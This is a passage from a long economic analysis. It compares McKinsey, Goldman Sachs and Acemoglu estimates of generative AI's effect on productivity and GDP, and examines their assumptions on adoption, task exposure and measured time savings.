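McKinsey valued improvements to work that companies already do. It left out new products and services. In PwC's 2017 estimate, new, better and more varied products and services accounted for 58 per cent of the gain. For customer service, McKinsey also left out any extra business from more satisfied customers.

The omission matters most in research. McKinsey put the gain in research and development at 10 to 15 per cent of what companies spend on it. If a drug company finds a new medicine sooner, the estimate therefore counts the savings on research but not the value of the medicine. Faster invention could also turn a level effect into a growth effect, as in the calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If AI speeds up invention a lot, McKinsey's total is too low, and more detail about existing costs would not show by how much.

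### Automation timelines and productivity growth

The use-case total isn't tied to a particular year, but McKinsey separately modelled the timing of automation for 47 countries. In that model, an activity counts as automated only after the technology can perform it, someone has built a working product, the product costs less than the workers, and firms have adopted it. Adoption has often taken decades.

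McKinsey ran an early and a late scenario. Half of the work activities people did in 2023 are automated by 2030 in the early scenario and by 2060 in the late one, with a midpoint around 2045. That midpoint was about a decade earlier than in McKinsey's previous estimates, mainly because generative AI led McKinsey to expect machines to match people sooner at tasks involving language.

The first condition is much closer to being met than the last. In 2023, McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for the United States at 57 per cent of working hours, with software agents able to do 44 per cent and robots 13 per cent. Since AI improved greatly between the two reports, the lower number must come from a change of method or coverage.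 Both figures measure task exposure, and the 57 per cent includes technology demonstrated only in a laboratory.

Cost keeps many of the robots out of use. According to Yee and colleagues, an advanced humanoid robot costs $150,000 to $500,000, and the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for widespread adoption. Even cheap and useful technology can spread slowly. By 2023, only about one in five companies ran most of their software in the cloud, although cloud services had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

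McKinsey used the same timing scenarios to estimate that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. All automation technologies together could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. These ranges are wide mainly because the scenarios assume different speeds of adoption. If half of today's work is not automated until 2060, firms will have automated only a small part of it by 2040.

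Compounded over the seventeen years from 2023, the annual range for generative AI comes to between 2 and 11 per cent, and the range for all automation to between 9 and 77 per cent. At the top of the automation range, automation alone would add more each year than the world economy normally grows. McKinsey assumes that workers whose tasks disappear move to other work in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022.

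The 3.4 percentage points are also a gross effect. Firms have been automating work for two centuries, so the usual trend already includes a good deal of the gain from automation. This affects the generative AI figure less because the technology is new, though generative AI may partly replace gains that older software would have delivered.

### Why value at full adoption is not a GDP forecast

McKinsey's totals compare today's economy with the same economy after every company has adopted the applications. A GDP forecast for a particular year, such as 2035, would depend on how many companies had adopted them by then. On the evidence so far, the pace of adoption will vary a lot between firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion said their company was scaling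 up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent. A company that is scaling up agents may also be doing so in only one department.

The same survey illustrates why companies' savings do not add up to an equal gain in GDP. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. The buyer saves the licence fee, but the software company loses a sale of the same size.

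World GDP was about $100 trillion when McKinsey published its estimates. If all of the $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion became extra output by 2040, it would add about 0.35 to 0.45 percentage points to annual growth, within McKinsey's range of 0.1 to 0.6. The use cases alone would add 0.15 to 0.25 points. The dollar estimates are therefore compatible in scale with McKinsey's modest growth figures. They look more impressive because the world economy is so large and because McKinsey gives no date for them.

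### The 2018 model of world GDP

Five years earlier, McKinsey had published an estimate of how much AI could add to GDP by a specific year. In *Modeling the impact of AI on the world economy* (2018), Jacques Bughin, Jeongmin Seong and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, simulated how companies would adopt five kinds of AI, such as computer vision and virtual assistants. They found that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or 1.2 per cent a year.

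This model included much of what the 2023 total leaves out. In its projection for 2030, about 70 per cent of companies have adopted at least one of five kinds of AI, but fewer than half have fully absorbed all five. New and better products add about 7 per cent to GDP, and automating labour adds about 11 per cent. The model then subtracted the cost of introducing AI and the harm from disruption, such as lower spending by people who lose their jobs. It also accounted for companies taking business from each other. Early adopters could double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that never adopt AI could lose about a fifth of theirs.

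The adoption rates and the size of each effect were still assumptions, partly based on surveys of what executives planned to do. The $13 trillion is also easy to misread, because McKinsey described it as 16 per cent of GDP "compared with today", meaning the economy of about 2017. Measured against PwC's 2030 baseline of $114 trillion, it is about 11 per cent, and the extra growth falls from 1.2 percentage points a year to about 0.9, almost the same as PwC's rate.

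The 2018 and 2023 estimates are not interchangeable. The 2018 estimate covers AI as people knew it before ChatGPT and assumes partial adoption by a set year, while the 2023 estimate covers generative AI and assumes full adoption at no specified date. Although the 2023 headline figure is newer, it is less useful for estimating future GDP.

### The 2025 and 2026 estimates

In November 2025, McKinsey again published an estimate for a specific year. Yee and colleagues estimated that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, in the middle scenario for adoption. They count every machine that automates work, whether or not it uses AI, so the estimate covers much more than generative AI. It also assumes that companies redesign whole workflows instead of automating one task at a time.

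The sum is close to a tenth of US GDP. If it all became extra output within five years, it would add almost 2 percentage points a year to US growth. That is near the middle of the 0.5 to 3.4 point range that McKinsey gave in 2023 for all automation, though that range ran to 2040 and covered many countries.

McKinsey's next estimate, *The AI Value Curve*, was much lower. Prokerala's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) reports a potential of $2.52 trillion a year worldwide and $960 billion for the United States, about a third of the $2.9 trillion McKinsey had estimated for the country eleven months earlier. The two estimates measure different things. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), the new one covers selected workplace tasks and counts AI only where it is cost-effective. It applies AI to work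 as companies organise it now, whereas the earlier one includes robots and assumes that companies reorganise the work. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Generate $2.52 Trillion Annually* lists financial services, education, technology and healthcare among the sectors that could gain most.

The table shows how much the definition changed from one McKinsey estimate to the next.

| Published | What McKinsey counted | Region | Adoption and date | Headline |
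|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GDP, after transition costs | World | Partial, by 2030 | $13tn |
| 2023 | Savings from 63 generative AI use cases | World | Full, undated | $2.6tn to $4.4tn a year |
| 2025 | Value from all agents and robots | United States | Middle scenario, by 2030 | $2.9tn a year |
| 2026 | Value from cost-effective AI on selected tasks | World | Potential value | $2.52tn a year |

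The 2026 total is slightly below the bottom of the 2023 range, although AI can do far more than it could in 2023. The two estimates cover different ranges of work and treat costs differently, so the lower total does not show that McKinsey now expects less from the technology.

The new treatment of costs is the more useful change. When McKinsey recalculated the total with AI costs 30 per cent higher, it fell by about a third, or $850 billion, to $1.67 trillion. The US figure also fell by a third, to $640 billion. McKinsey calls this a modelled scenario, not a prediction. It published no similar test of its use-case total in 2023.

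A fall of 34 per cent is surprisingly large. If the $2.52 trillion is what companies keep after paying for AI, they would have to be spending at least $2.8 trillion a year on AI for these tasks (0.85 / 0.3) for a 30 per cent price rise to remove $850 billion. That spending would exceed the gain itself. Alternatively, McKinsey may count the full value of every task that AI can do more cheaply than a person. A small price rise could then remove a task's whole value from the total, even though the company would lose very little by giving the task back to a person. In that case, the real economic loss would be much smaller than $850 billion.

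The reason costs rise also matters. Prokerala reports McKinsey's estimate that investment in AI infrastructure could reach about $7 trillion by 2030, and that AI would have to generate around $760 billion a year in profits to justify it. If suppliers raise their prices to earn those profits, part of what their customers lose becomes the suppliers' income and remains in GDP. If AI becomes more expensive because chips and electricity are scarce, the economy uses more resources for the same work and loses that part of the value.

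## How Goldman Sachs arrived at 7 per cent

In a March 2023 Goldman Sachs note, Hatzius and colleagues started from the tasks that make up people's jobs. They estimated how much of this work generative AI could do, converted that share into a gain in US labour productivity, and extended the result to other countries. This gave them an estimated productivity gain of about 15 per cent. They give the 7 per cent figure for world GDP on the last page of their argument, without explaining it.

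### Scoring work by difficulty

Hatzius and colleagues chose the 13 exposed activities from O*NET's 39 by reviewing earlier research on the likely uses of generative AI. The table illustrates the difficulty cut-off, level 4 out of 7, for five of them with examples from the note's appendix.

| Activity | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Follow a standard blueprint | Review a budget | Study international tax laws |
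| Processing information | Work out shipping costs for packages | Work out adjustments to insurance claims | Compile data for a complex scientific report |
| Scheduling | Book patients into a fixed timetable | Draw up the rota for a large shop | Plan a complex conference with parallel sessions |
| Administration | Complete routine paperwork | Complete a small firm's tax forms | Direct employee benefits at a large computer sales firm |
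| Monitoring | Check whether bread has finished baking | Test electrical circuits | Check on a patient in critical care |

For each occupation, the economists calculated the share of essential tasks that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex ones. Suppose a job is equal parts information processing at level 3, scheduling at level 5 and childcare. In simplified form, the method counts only the information processing, so the job is one-third exposed. The economists treated occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work as not exposed at all.

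About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and in most of those AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload. Weighted by employment, the exposed share was 25 per cent of all US work. It was 46 per cent in office and administrative support, 44 per cent in legal work and only 6 per cent in construction. To estimate the global share, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. They arrived at 18 per cent, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

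A quarter was a cautious estimate at the time. The bank listed five earlier studies for comparison, with estimates ranging from 23 to 47 per cent, partly because some included robots. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI and robots could also do physical work, their estimate rose to 35 per cent.

The difficulty scale is a weak point because it measures how hard tasks are for people, not for AI. Checking a loaf of bread is a level 2 task, but a chatbot can't do it without a camera or a sensor in the oven. Explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience is level 6, and current chatbots do it well. A single cut-off therefore includes some easy tasks that AI can't do alone and excludes some hard tasks that it can. By late 2026, excluding hard tasks is probably the larger error, because AI has improved so much at difficult desk work.

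### From exposed work to productivity growth

Hatzius and colleagues then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half the tasks are exposed, which make up 7 per cent of US employment. In jobs with 10 to 49 per cent exposure, another 63 per cent of employment, AI would help workers. The remaining 30 per cent would see no effect. They introduced the 50 per cent threshold "for illustration", but the resulting 7 per cent became part of their main estimate.

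The productivity gain has three parts. First, if AI takes over the work of seven out of 100 workers, the other 93 produce as much as all 100 did before, so output per worker rises by 7.5 per cent. Second, the seven find slightly less productive jobs, as the bank assumes most displaced workers will. If they are 90 per cent as productive as before, total output rises to 6.3 per cent above its original level, while the gain in output per worker slips from 7.5 to 6.3 per cent. Third, AI helps 63 of the other workers get more done in their existing jobs.

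The last part matters most. If nobody loses a job, the calculation still gives a gain in US productivity growth of 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with just under 1.5 in the main version.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated the size of this speed-up from five studies of firms that had adopted AI early. The estimates ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 pp of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 2.6. One of the studies is an earlier version of the German study that PwC used for its 2025 scenarios. All five date from 2022 or before, so they concern older kinds of AI, and Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results hard to extrapolate. The studies may also overstate what an average firm would gain, because early adopters tend to be the firms with the most use for a technology.

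The note doesn't give the formula, but the version without job losses allows a rough check. A gain of 1.2 pp a year compounds to about 13 per cent over ten years. If it all comes from the 70 per cent of workers whose jobs are exposed, they become about 18 per cent more productive, or 1.7 pp a year. That equals the lowest estimate from the five studies, so the bank seems to have used the evidence cautiously, although it assumed that the yearly gain would continue for a decade.

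Hatzius and colleagues also found historical support for their estimate. Annual US productivity growth was about 1.5 pp higher for ten years after the electric motor and the personal computer had each reached roughly half of businesses. Their own ten-year period therefore begins when about half of businesses have adopted AI. These precedents make the estimate more plausible, but two past booms are too few to show whether AI will produce a third.

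For other countries, the bank assumed that differences in industry mix explain most of the differences in productivity gains, which gave a world average of 1.4 pp a year. This is close to the US figure even though exposure is much lower worldwide (18 per cent against 25), probably because the two world figures are weighted differently. The exposure figure is based on numbers of workers, so India's large workforce has a big effect on it, while the productivity figure weights countries at market exchange rates, which gives rich economies most of the influence.

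### How the difficulty cut-off drives the result

Hatzius and colleagues recalculated the US gain under eight other sets of assumptions. Four of them change only how capable AI becomes:

| AI's ability | US work exposed | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 pp |
| Slightly less powerful | 20% | 0.8 pp |
| Main estimate (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 pp |
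| Slightly more powerful | 26% | 2.4 pp |
| Much more powerful (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 pp |

Both ends of the bank's published range, 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, come from this one assumption. Over ten years, the lower figure compounds to a gain of 3 per cent and the higher to 33 per cent.

The other scenarios have less effect. Displacing many more workers raises the gain to 2.4 pp a year. The gain falls to 0.7 pp a year if adoption takes twenty years and to 0.5 pp if it takes thirty, but the country ends up about as rich because the smaller boost lasts longer. Only AI's ability and the number of displaced workers change how rich it ends up.

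Raising the cut-off from level 4 to level 6 adds only 2 percentage points to the share of exposed work but nearly doubles the productivity gain, and the note does not explain why. Part of the reason may be the halfway line, above which the bank counts workers as replaced by AI rather than helped by it. Office and administrative work averages 46 per cent exposure, so a small increase could push many of those jobs over the line. The bank may also have assumed that more capable AI saves more time on the same tasks. That would be sensible, but the exposure figure, which readers see first, would then be a poor guide to the size of the gain.

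The published scenarios never vary the speed-up from the adopter studies on its own, even though most of the main estimate depends on it.

### Why 7 per cent and not 15

If people work as many hours as before, the 1.4 pp annual boost to productivity growth should raise world GDP by about 15 per cent over ten years. Hatzius and colleagues write only that "applying" their productivity estimate to the countries they cover implies a 7 per cent rise in GDP. The bank's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, gives the 7 per cent and the 1.5 pp in the same sentence, also without reconciling them.

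By July 2023 the bank had described 7 per cent as the direct effect, according to Kamel (2023) in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade*. The gain could be closer to 13 per cent if very few workers lost their jobs permanently and the capital stock grew in line with productivity.

Capital matters because workers who get through more work usually need more equipment and space. If AI lets a furniture maker's designers and managers handle 15 per cent more orders, the firm can't make 15 per cent more furniture with the same number of saws. In the standard growth model:

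growth in output = labour's share of income × growth in effective labour + capital's share × growth in capital

Effective labour means hours worked, adjusted for how much people can do in an hour. In *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman Sachs research report, Joseph Briggs puts labour's share in the United States at 62 per cent. A 15 per cent rise in effective labour therefore raises output by about 9 per cent (0.62 × 15) if capital stays fixed. If capital also grows by 15 per cent, it adds another 6 points, for a total of 15 per cent.

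Holding capital fixed therefore lowers the estimate from 15 to 9 per cent by itself. On the US figures, output would rise by 7 per cent if about half of the displaced workers also never returned to work (0.62 × 11.5), though the bank may have reached the number another way.

Neither condition fits the rest of the 2023 note well. Hatzius and colleagues assume that most displaced workers find new jobs, and firms are very unlikely to adopt AI throughout the economy for ten years without adding to their capital. On the bank's assumptions, 15 per cent summarises the gain at full adoption better than the headline 7 per cent.

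In October 2023, seven months after publishing its 7 per cent estimate, Goldman Sachs raised its range for the long-run gain in world GDP from 7–13 per cent to 10–15 per cent, as Cabral reported in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says* (2023).

### The net figure of 0.4 percentage points

In the same month, Goldman Sachs added AI to its regular growth forecasts for the first time, and the effect was much smaller. Anstey (2023) reported in *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* that AI would add 0.1 pp to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 pp in 2034, which put the forecast for US growth in 2034 at 2.3 per cent. The forecast boost for that year was 0.3 pp in the euro area and 0.2 pp in China.

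The 0.4 pp boost is for the last year of the forecast, not an average for the decade. If the boost rises evenly from 2027, it adds only about 2 per cent to US GDP in total by 2034.

Timing explains part of the difference from 15 per cent. The bank expected few firms to use AI widely before the second half of the 2020s, so much of the gain would come after 2034. Briggs puts AI's total contribution to US GDP by that year at 6.1 per cent, well under half of the gain at full adoption.

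The rest of the difference comes from converting a gross effect to a net one. Firms that buy AI spend less on other technology that would also have raised productivity. Cabral quotes the bank's finding that information and communication technology had recently driven almost half of labour productivity growth, so the overlap between AI and the existing trend could be large.

The bank expected underlying productivity growth to slow, citing research that total factor productivity tends to rise by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage. An economy that adds 2 units of output a year grows by 2 per cent when output is 100, but by only 1 per cent when output is 200. Some of AI's contribution therefore goes towards keeping growth at its usual rate.

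| US gain | Size |
|---|---|
| Whole contribution of AI at full adoption | 15% of GDP |
| Whole contribution of AI by 2034 | 6.1% of GDP |
| Increase over the bank's earlier forecast by 2034 | about 2% of GDP |

The bottom row is the rough sum of the yearly boosts. If that sum is right, the subtraction removes about two-thirds of AI's contribution by 2034. A finance ministry planning its tax revenue needs the net figure, because its existing forecasts already allow for new technology.

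In deciding how much to subtract, the bank assumed that AI would be like earlier technologies. According to Anstey, the bank counted only three lasting breaks in productivity growth since the 1500s and did not expect AI to cause another. If AI did cause one, growth would rise well above the old trend and the bank would have subtracted too much.

Even Goldman Sachs has mixed up these figures. The introduction to *Gen AI* attributes to Briggs a forecast that AI will raise US productivity by 9 per cent and GDP by 6.1 per cent, both over the next decade. But the 9 per cent is the TFP gain at full adoption, and the 6.1 per cent is the GDP gain by 2034, when adoption is still incomplete. The two gains can't cover the same period, because additional investment makes the GDP gain larger than the TFP gain. The same issue compares both figures with Acemoglu's much lower estimates.

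### The bank's view in late 2026

Goldman Sachs has barely changed its estimate of AI's eventual effect. In January 2026, Briggs and Sarah Dong still expected AI to raise labour productivity by 15 per cent and thought it could automate 25 per cent of work hours, as Edwards reported in *'Humans could go the way of horses'* (2026). They estimated that 6 to 7 per cent of jobs would disappear during the transition, nearly the same share as in 2023. They based the new estimate on the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses, whereas the 2023 estimate used the halfway line.

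The unchanged 25 per cent is surprising, given how far AI has advanced since March 2023. AI can now do some of the level 6 tasks, so the bank's more optimistic 2023 scenarios deserve more weight than they did then, at least as a guide to what full adoption could bring. But the gains had yet to appear in the national figures by March 2026, when the bank found no economy-wide link between AI and productivity, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

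The bank's growth forecasts are also similar to those of 2023. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts productivity growth at 1.7 per cent a year until 2029 and 1.9 per cent in the early 2030s. Potential GDP growth, the rate the economy can sustain, rises from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Adding the full 1.5 percentage points to the pre-pandemic average of 1.2 per cent would give productivity growth of 2.7 per cent, so the bank does not expect the boom it forecast in 2023 to be fully under way by then. Its economist Manuel Abecasis thinks growth could be higher mainly if AI is adopted faster or makes human input in knowledge work redundant. Disappointing AI investment is one of the things that could lower it.

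The amount of investment has changed most. In July 2023, according to Kamel, the bank expected global AI investment to approach $200 billion by 2025. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives the bank's latest figures as $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027. The definitions may differ, but investment has grown much faster than the bank expected.

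This spending adds to GDP whether or not AI ever makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built. The immediate effect is smaller than you would expect from the amount spent. In September 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* put AI's current net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 pp. Imports are one likely reason, since statisticians count the chips that American firms buy abroad as investment but then subtract them from GDP as imports.

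Investment also raises growth only while it is increasing. If firms spend the same amount next year as this year, GDP stays higher but the spending adds nothing further to growth. Hatzius expected the boost from the AI boom to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026). His main forecast was still that the investment would pay off through higher productivity and profits. He added that one of the main ways this would happen is through labour market disruption, which hurts the economy in the short run.

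## How Acemoglu arrived at less than 1 per cent

Acemoglu multiplied three numbers: the share of work that AI could do, the fraction of that work for which firms would find AI profitable within ten years, and the average saving where they use it. He put the first at 20 per cent of US work, close to Goldman Sachs' 25 per cent. But the bank's 15 per cent gain is for an economy that has fully adopted AI, while he expected firms to leave more than three-quarters of the work AI could do unchanged.

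### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication is based on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total productivity by the gain times that activity's share of the economy.

Suppose an economy consists of farming, which costs $80 a year, and bookkeeping, which costs $20, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10 per cent. The same accounts now take $18 worth of labour and equipment, which frees $2 worth for other uses. If that labour and equipment is worth as much in farming as it was in bookkeeping, the economy can produce about $2 more from the same resources, and TFP rises by 2 per cent. This is bookkeeping's share of the economy times the percentage saving (0.20 × 0.10). A 10 per cent saving in farming would have raised TFP by 8 per cent.

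The theorem holds only if the freed resources are about as valuable elsewhere, which is roughly true in competitive markets with little unemployment. The gain must also be small, because a large one changes the shares. If AI cut the cost of bookkeeping by 90 per cent and farmers wanted no more of it than before, bookkeeping would cost only $2, and a further 10 per cent saving would add about 0.2 per cent to TFP instead of 2 per cent. If people found many new uses for cheaper bookkeeping, the gain would be larger than the theorem implies.

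Acemoglu values the formula because it ties forecasts to specific assumptions. Anyone who expects AI to raise TFP by 10 per cent, for example, has to assume a saving of roughly 20 per cent across half the economy. But the formula can't show which savings are realistic, and he concedes that both the tasks and the savings are hugely uncertain.

### The calculation

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. The 14.4 per cent is a saving on all costs. He scaled it down from a 27 per cent saving on labour, because an office that needs less staff time still pays the same rent. The two figures imply that labour accounts for about 53 per cent of costs.

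The table follows $100 of costs through the calculation.

| Step | Share kept | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs | 53% | $53.30 |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | $10.70 |
| Tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | $2.45 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | $0.66 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them changes the result in the same proportion. If one input is half what it should be, the result will also be half what it should be.

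### Which tasks are exposed

The exposure data come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly by researchers at OpenAI. A task counted as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in the O*NET database. People rated the database's 2,087 more general work activities and some of the tasks.

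The raters sorted tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, as with translating a text. It is indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build software around the model, such as a program that suggests replies for customer service agents to use in live conversations. Everything else is unexposed, including repairing faulty products on a production line.

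Eloundou and colleagues combined the groups into three measures, named α, β and ζ:

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4's ratings | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Directly exposed tasks | 14% | 15% |
| β | Directly exposed tasks plus half of the indirectly exposed | 35% | 31% |
| ζ | All exposed tasks | 56% | 47% |

The averages are close, but GPT-4 and the human raters often chose different tasks. On direct exposure they agreed 81 per cent of the time, but two raters who each picked about 15 per cent of tasks at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 for the broadest measure. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were rating. Eloundou and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation, and also found that GPT-4's answers changed with the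 wording of its instructions.

Instead of these three measures, Acemoglu used a more detailed index from the study's 2024 version, also coded with GPT-4's help, which grades how much of each task AI could perform. He counted a task as zero if AI could do half of it or less, so a report that AI could research but not write might add nothing to his total. He then weighted occupations by their share of US wages and got 20 per cent, between α and β.

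The ratings Acemoglu adopted also have no timeline. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would build the extra software or how fast firms would adopt it, so Acemoglu's ten-year horizon has to come from his second input.

### How much of the exposed work is profitable to automate

That input, 23 per cent, comes from a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the cost of building a vision system with the wages it would save. They found 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked people who knew each job how accurate a system would have to be.

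One of the study's examples is a small bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food could save at most about $14,000 a year. In the study's main case, engineering alone costs $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year after that. Even a basic version, with free data and computing, costs $165,000 to set up and $123,000 a year to maintain, so checking by eye is cheaper.

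Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison across the economy and found that automation would be cost-effective for tasks that make up 23 per cent of the wages businesses pay for vision work. Firm size limited the share, because few firms have enough people doing the same visual task for the savings to cover the cost of their own system. A company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

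The 23 per cent is an estimate for the time of the study, not for ten years later. Svanberg and colleagues describe it as the share attractive to automate "at today's costs", based on wages from 2022 and computing prices from 2023. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, likewise describes a first phase of automating tasks where existing technology is already cost-effective, followed by a slower phase that depends on cheaper AI or new business models.

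The study's projections vary widely depending on how fast costs fall. If the cost of a system falls by 50 per cent a year, automation is cost-effective for half of vision work by 2026. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Svanberg and colleagues assumed computing would get 22 per cent cheaper each year, but expected the costs of data and engineering to fall less predictably.

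Using 23 per cent for a ten-year forecast would be right if firms took a decade to automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, and no others became profitable in the meantime. The delay is plausible, but it is much harder to believe that falling costs would make no more tasks profitable. Acemoglu did calculate a version with cheaper graphics chips, which raised the TFP gain to about 0.9 per cent. But in the vision study, cheaper engineering and data made more difference than cheaper computing.

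Acemoglu's larger assumption is that a figure for vision also holds for language. Vision tasks account for only 1.6 per cent of US pay, and he applied their profitability rate to tasks worth 20 per cent. Svanberg and colleagues expected their reasoning to apply to language models in general, because a model would often still need training on a firm's own products. But they noted that language AI transfers between jobs much better than vision AI and that firms already hold plenty of text to train it on. A chatbot subscription to help with orders and invoices is within the budget of the bakery that can't afford a $1.77 million camera system.

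The vision study includes an estimate that fits such a service better. If a single system could do each task for every firm in the country, automation would already have been worth the cost for 88 per cent of vision work, nearly four times the share Acemoglu used. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vision services could spread that quickly, since suppliers would have to persuade many separate customers to sign up and share data. Those obstacles also slow the sale of language AI, but its developers have already built general systems that millions of firms can rent, so 23 per cent is probably too low for language tasks.

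The group's newest study, which shares four of the five earlier authors, gives a lower figure for individual firms. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because the last few points of accuracy are very expensive. The paper finds that firms could profitably automate about 11 per cent of pay for vision tasks, but that the figure "rises substantially" when firms across the economy share a system. The result supports Acemoglu's view that technical ability is a poor guide to what is profitable to automate. It also makes his choice between firm-built and shared systems matter even more.

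### How much AI saves

Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving on labour is the average of two results, 40 and 14 per cent.

The 40 per cent comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and gave each person two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups put in the same effort. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

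The group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task, and the group with it took 11 minutes less. The quality of their work was also 18 per cent higher, but Acemoglu's average does not include that gain. About a fifth of the people offered ChatGPT did not use it, and some in the other group used it anyway, so the experiment probably understates ChatGPT's effect on those who used it.

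But the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because they required clear, generic writing and did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. A third of the people in the ChatGPT group said they had handed in its first answer unedited. Noy and Zhang expected the effect on productivity to be somewhat smaller in real work.

The 14 per cent comes from the study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond that McKinsey also used. The company introduced its AI assistant in stages, and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that this let the researchers treat the rollout as a natural experiment. They could compare agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), another review, notes that the assistant helped newer and less skilled workers most, with no significant benefit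 for the most skilled. Because the study covers people doing their normal jobs, it is a better guide to everyday work than a half-hour exercise, but it is limited to one occupation at one company.

Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent is a fall in time per task, while the 14 per cent is a rise in problems solved per hour, equivalent to a fall of about 12 per cent in time per problem. Averaging the two falls gives 26 per cent instead of 27, which would lower the TFP gain only from 0.66 to 0.64 per cent.

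The difference between the two studies' results matters more. The TFP gain would be 0.34 per cent based on the customer support result alone and 0.98 per cent based on the writing experiment alone. Two studies are too few to show what AI saves in accounting or insurance, let alone across a fifth of the economy's work.

Acemoglu's assumed saving also doesn't match the first input. A task counts as exposed under the original ratings only if AI could halve the time it takes, yet Acemoglu assigned a saving of about a quarter. This is defensible because the ratings are judgements, while the savings were measured. Eloundou and colleagues themselves guessed that real savings would be lower than their ratings implied. But taking the ratings literally would give a gain nearly twice as large.

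Acemoglu left a third experiment out of his main average because he thought its result was less likely to apply broadly. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Only 35 people in each group finished the task and survey, and the uncertainty range for the reduction was 21 to 89 per cent. All but one of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

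Adding this result raises the average labour saving to about 37 per cent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 per cent. Later studies support his caution. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found a 26 per cent increase, with a standard error of about 10 points. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that every later extension to a broader group of developers found a smaller gain than the original Copilot study. These comparisons mostly involve assistants that suggest code, so they reveal little about what firms can save with newer agents that write whole programs.

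More recent evidence from customer service suggests that AI's benefit can extend to steps where it isn't used. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an assistant helped agents most while they were identifying a problem and proposing a solution. The agents also worked faster later in the conversation, when the assistant was no longer available. A calculation that values each task separately could leave out part of this gain.

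### From productivity to GDP

To turn the TFP gain into a GDP figure, Acemoglu had to estimate how much extra capital firms would buy. He first assumed the capital stock would grow in proportion to TFP. This gave a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 per cent over ten years, or about 1.4 to 1.8 times the TFP gain.

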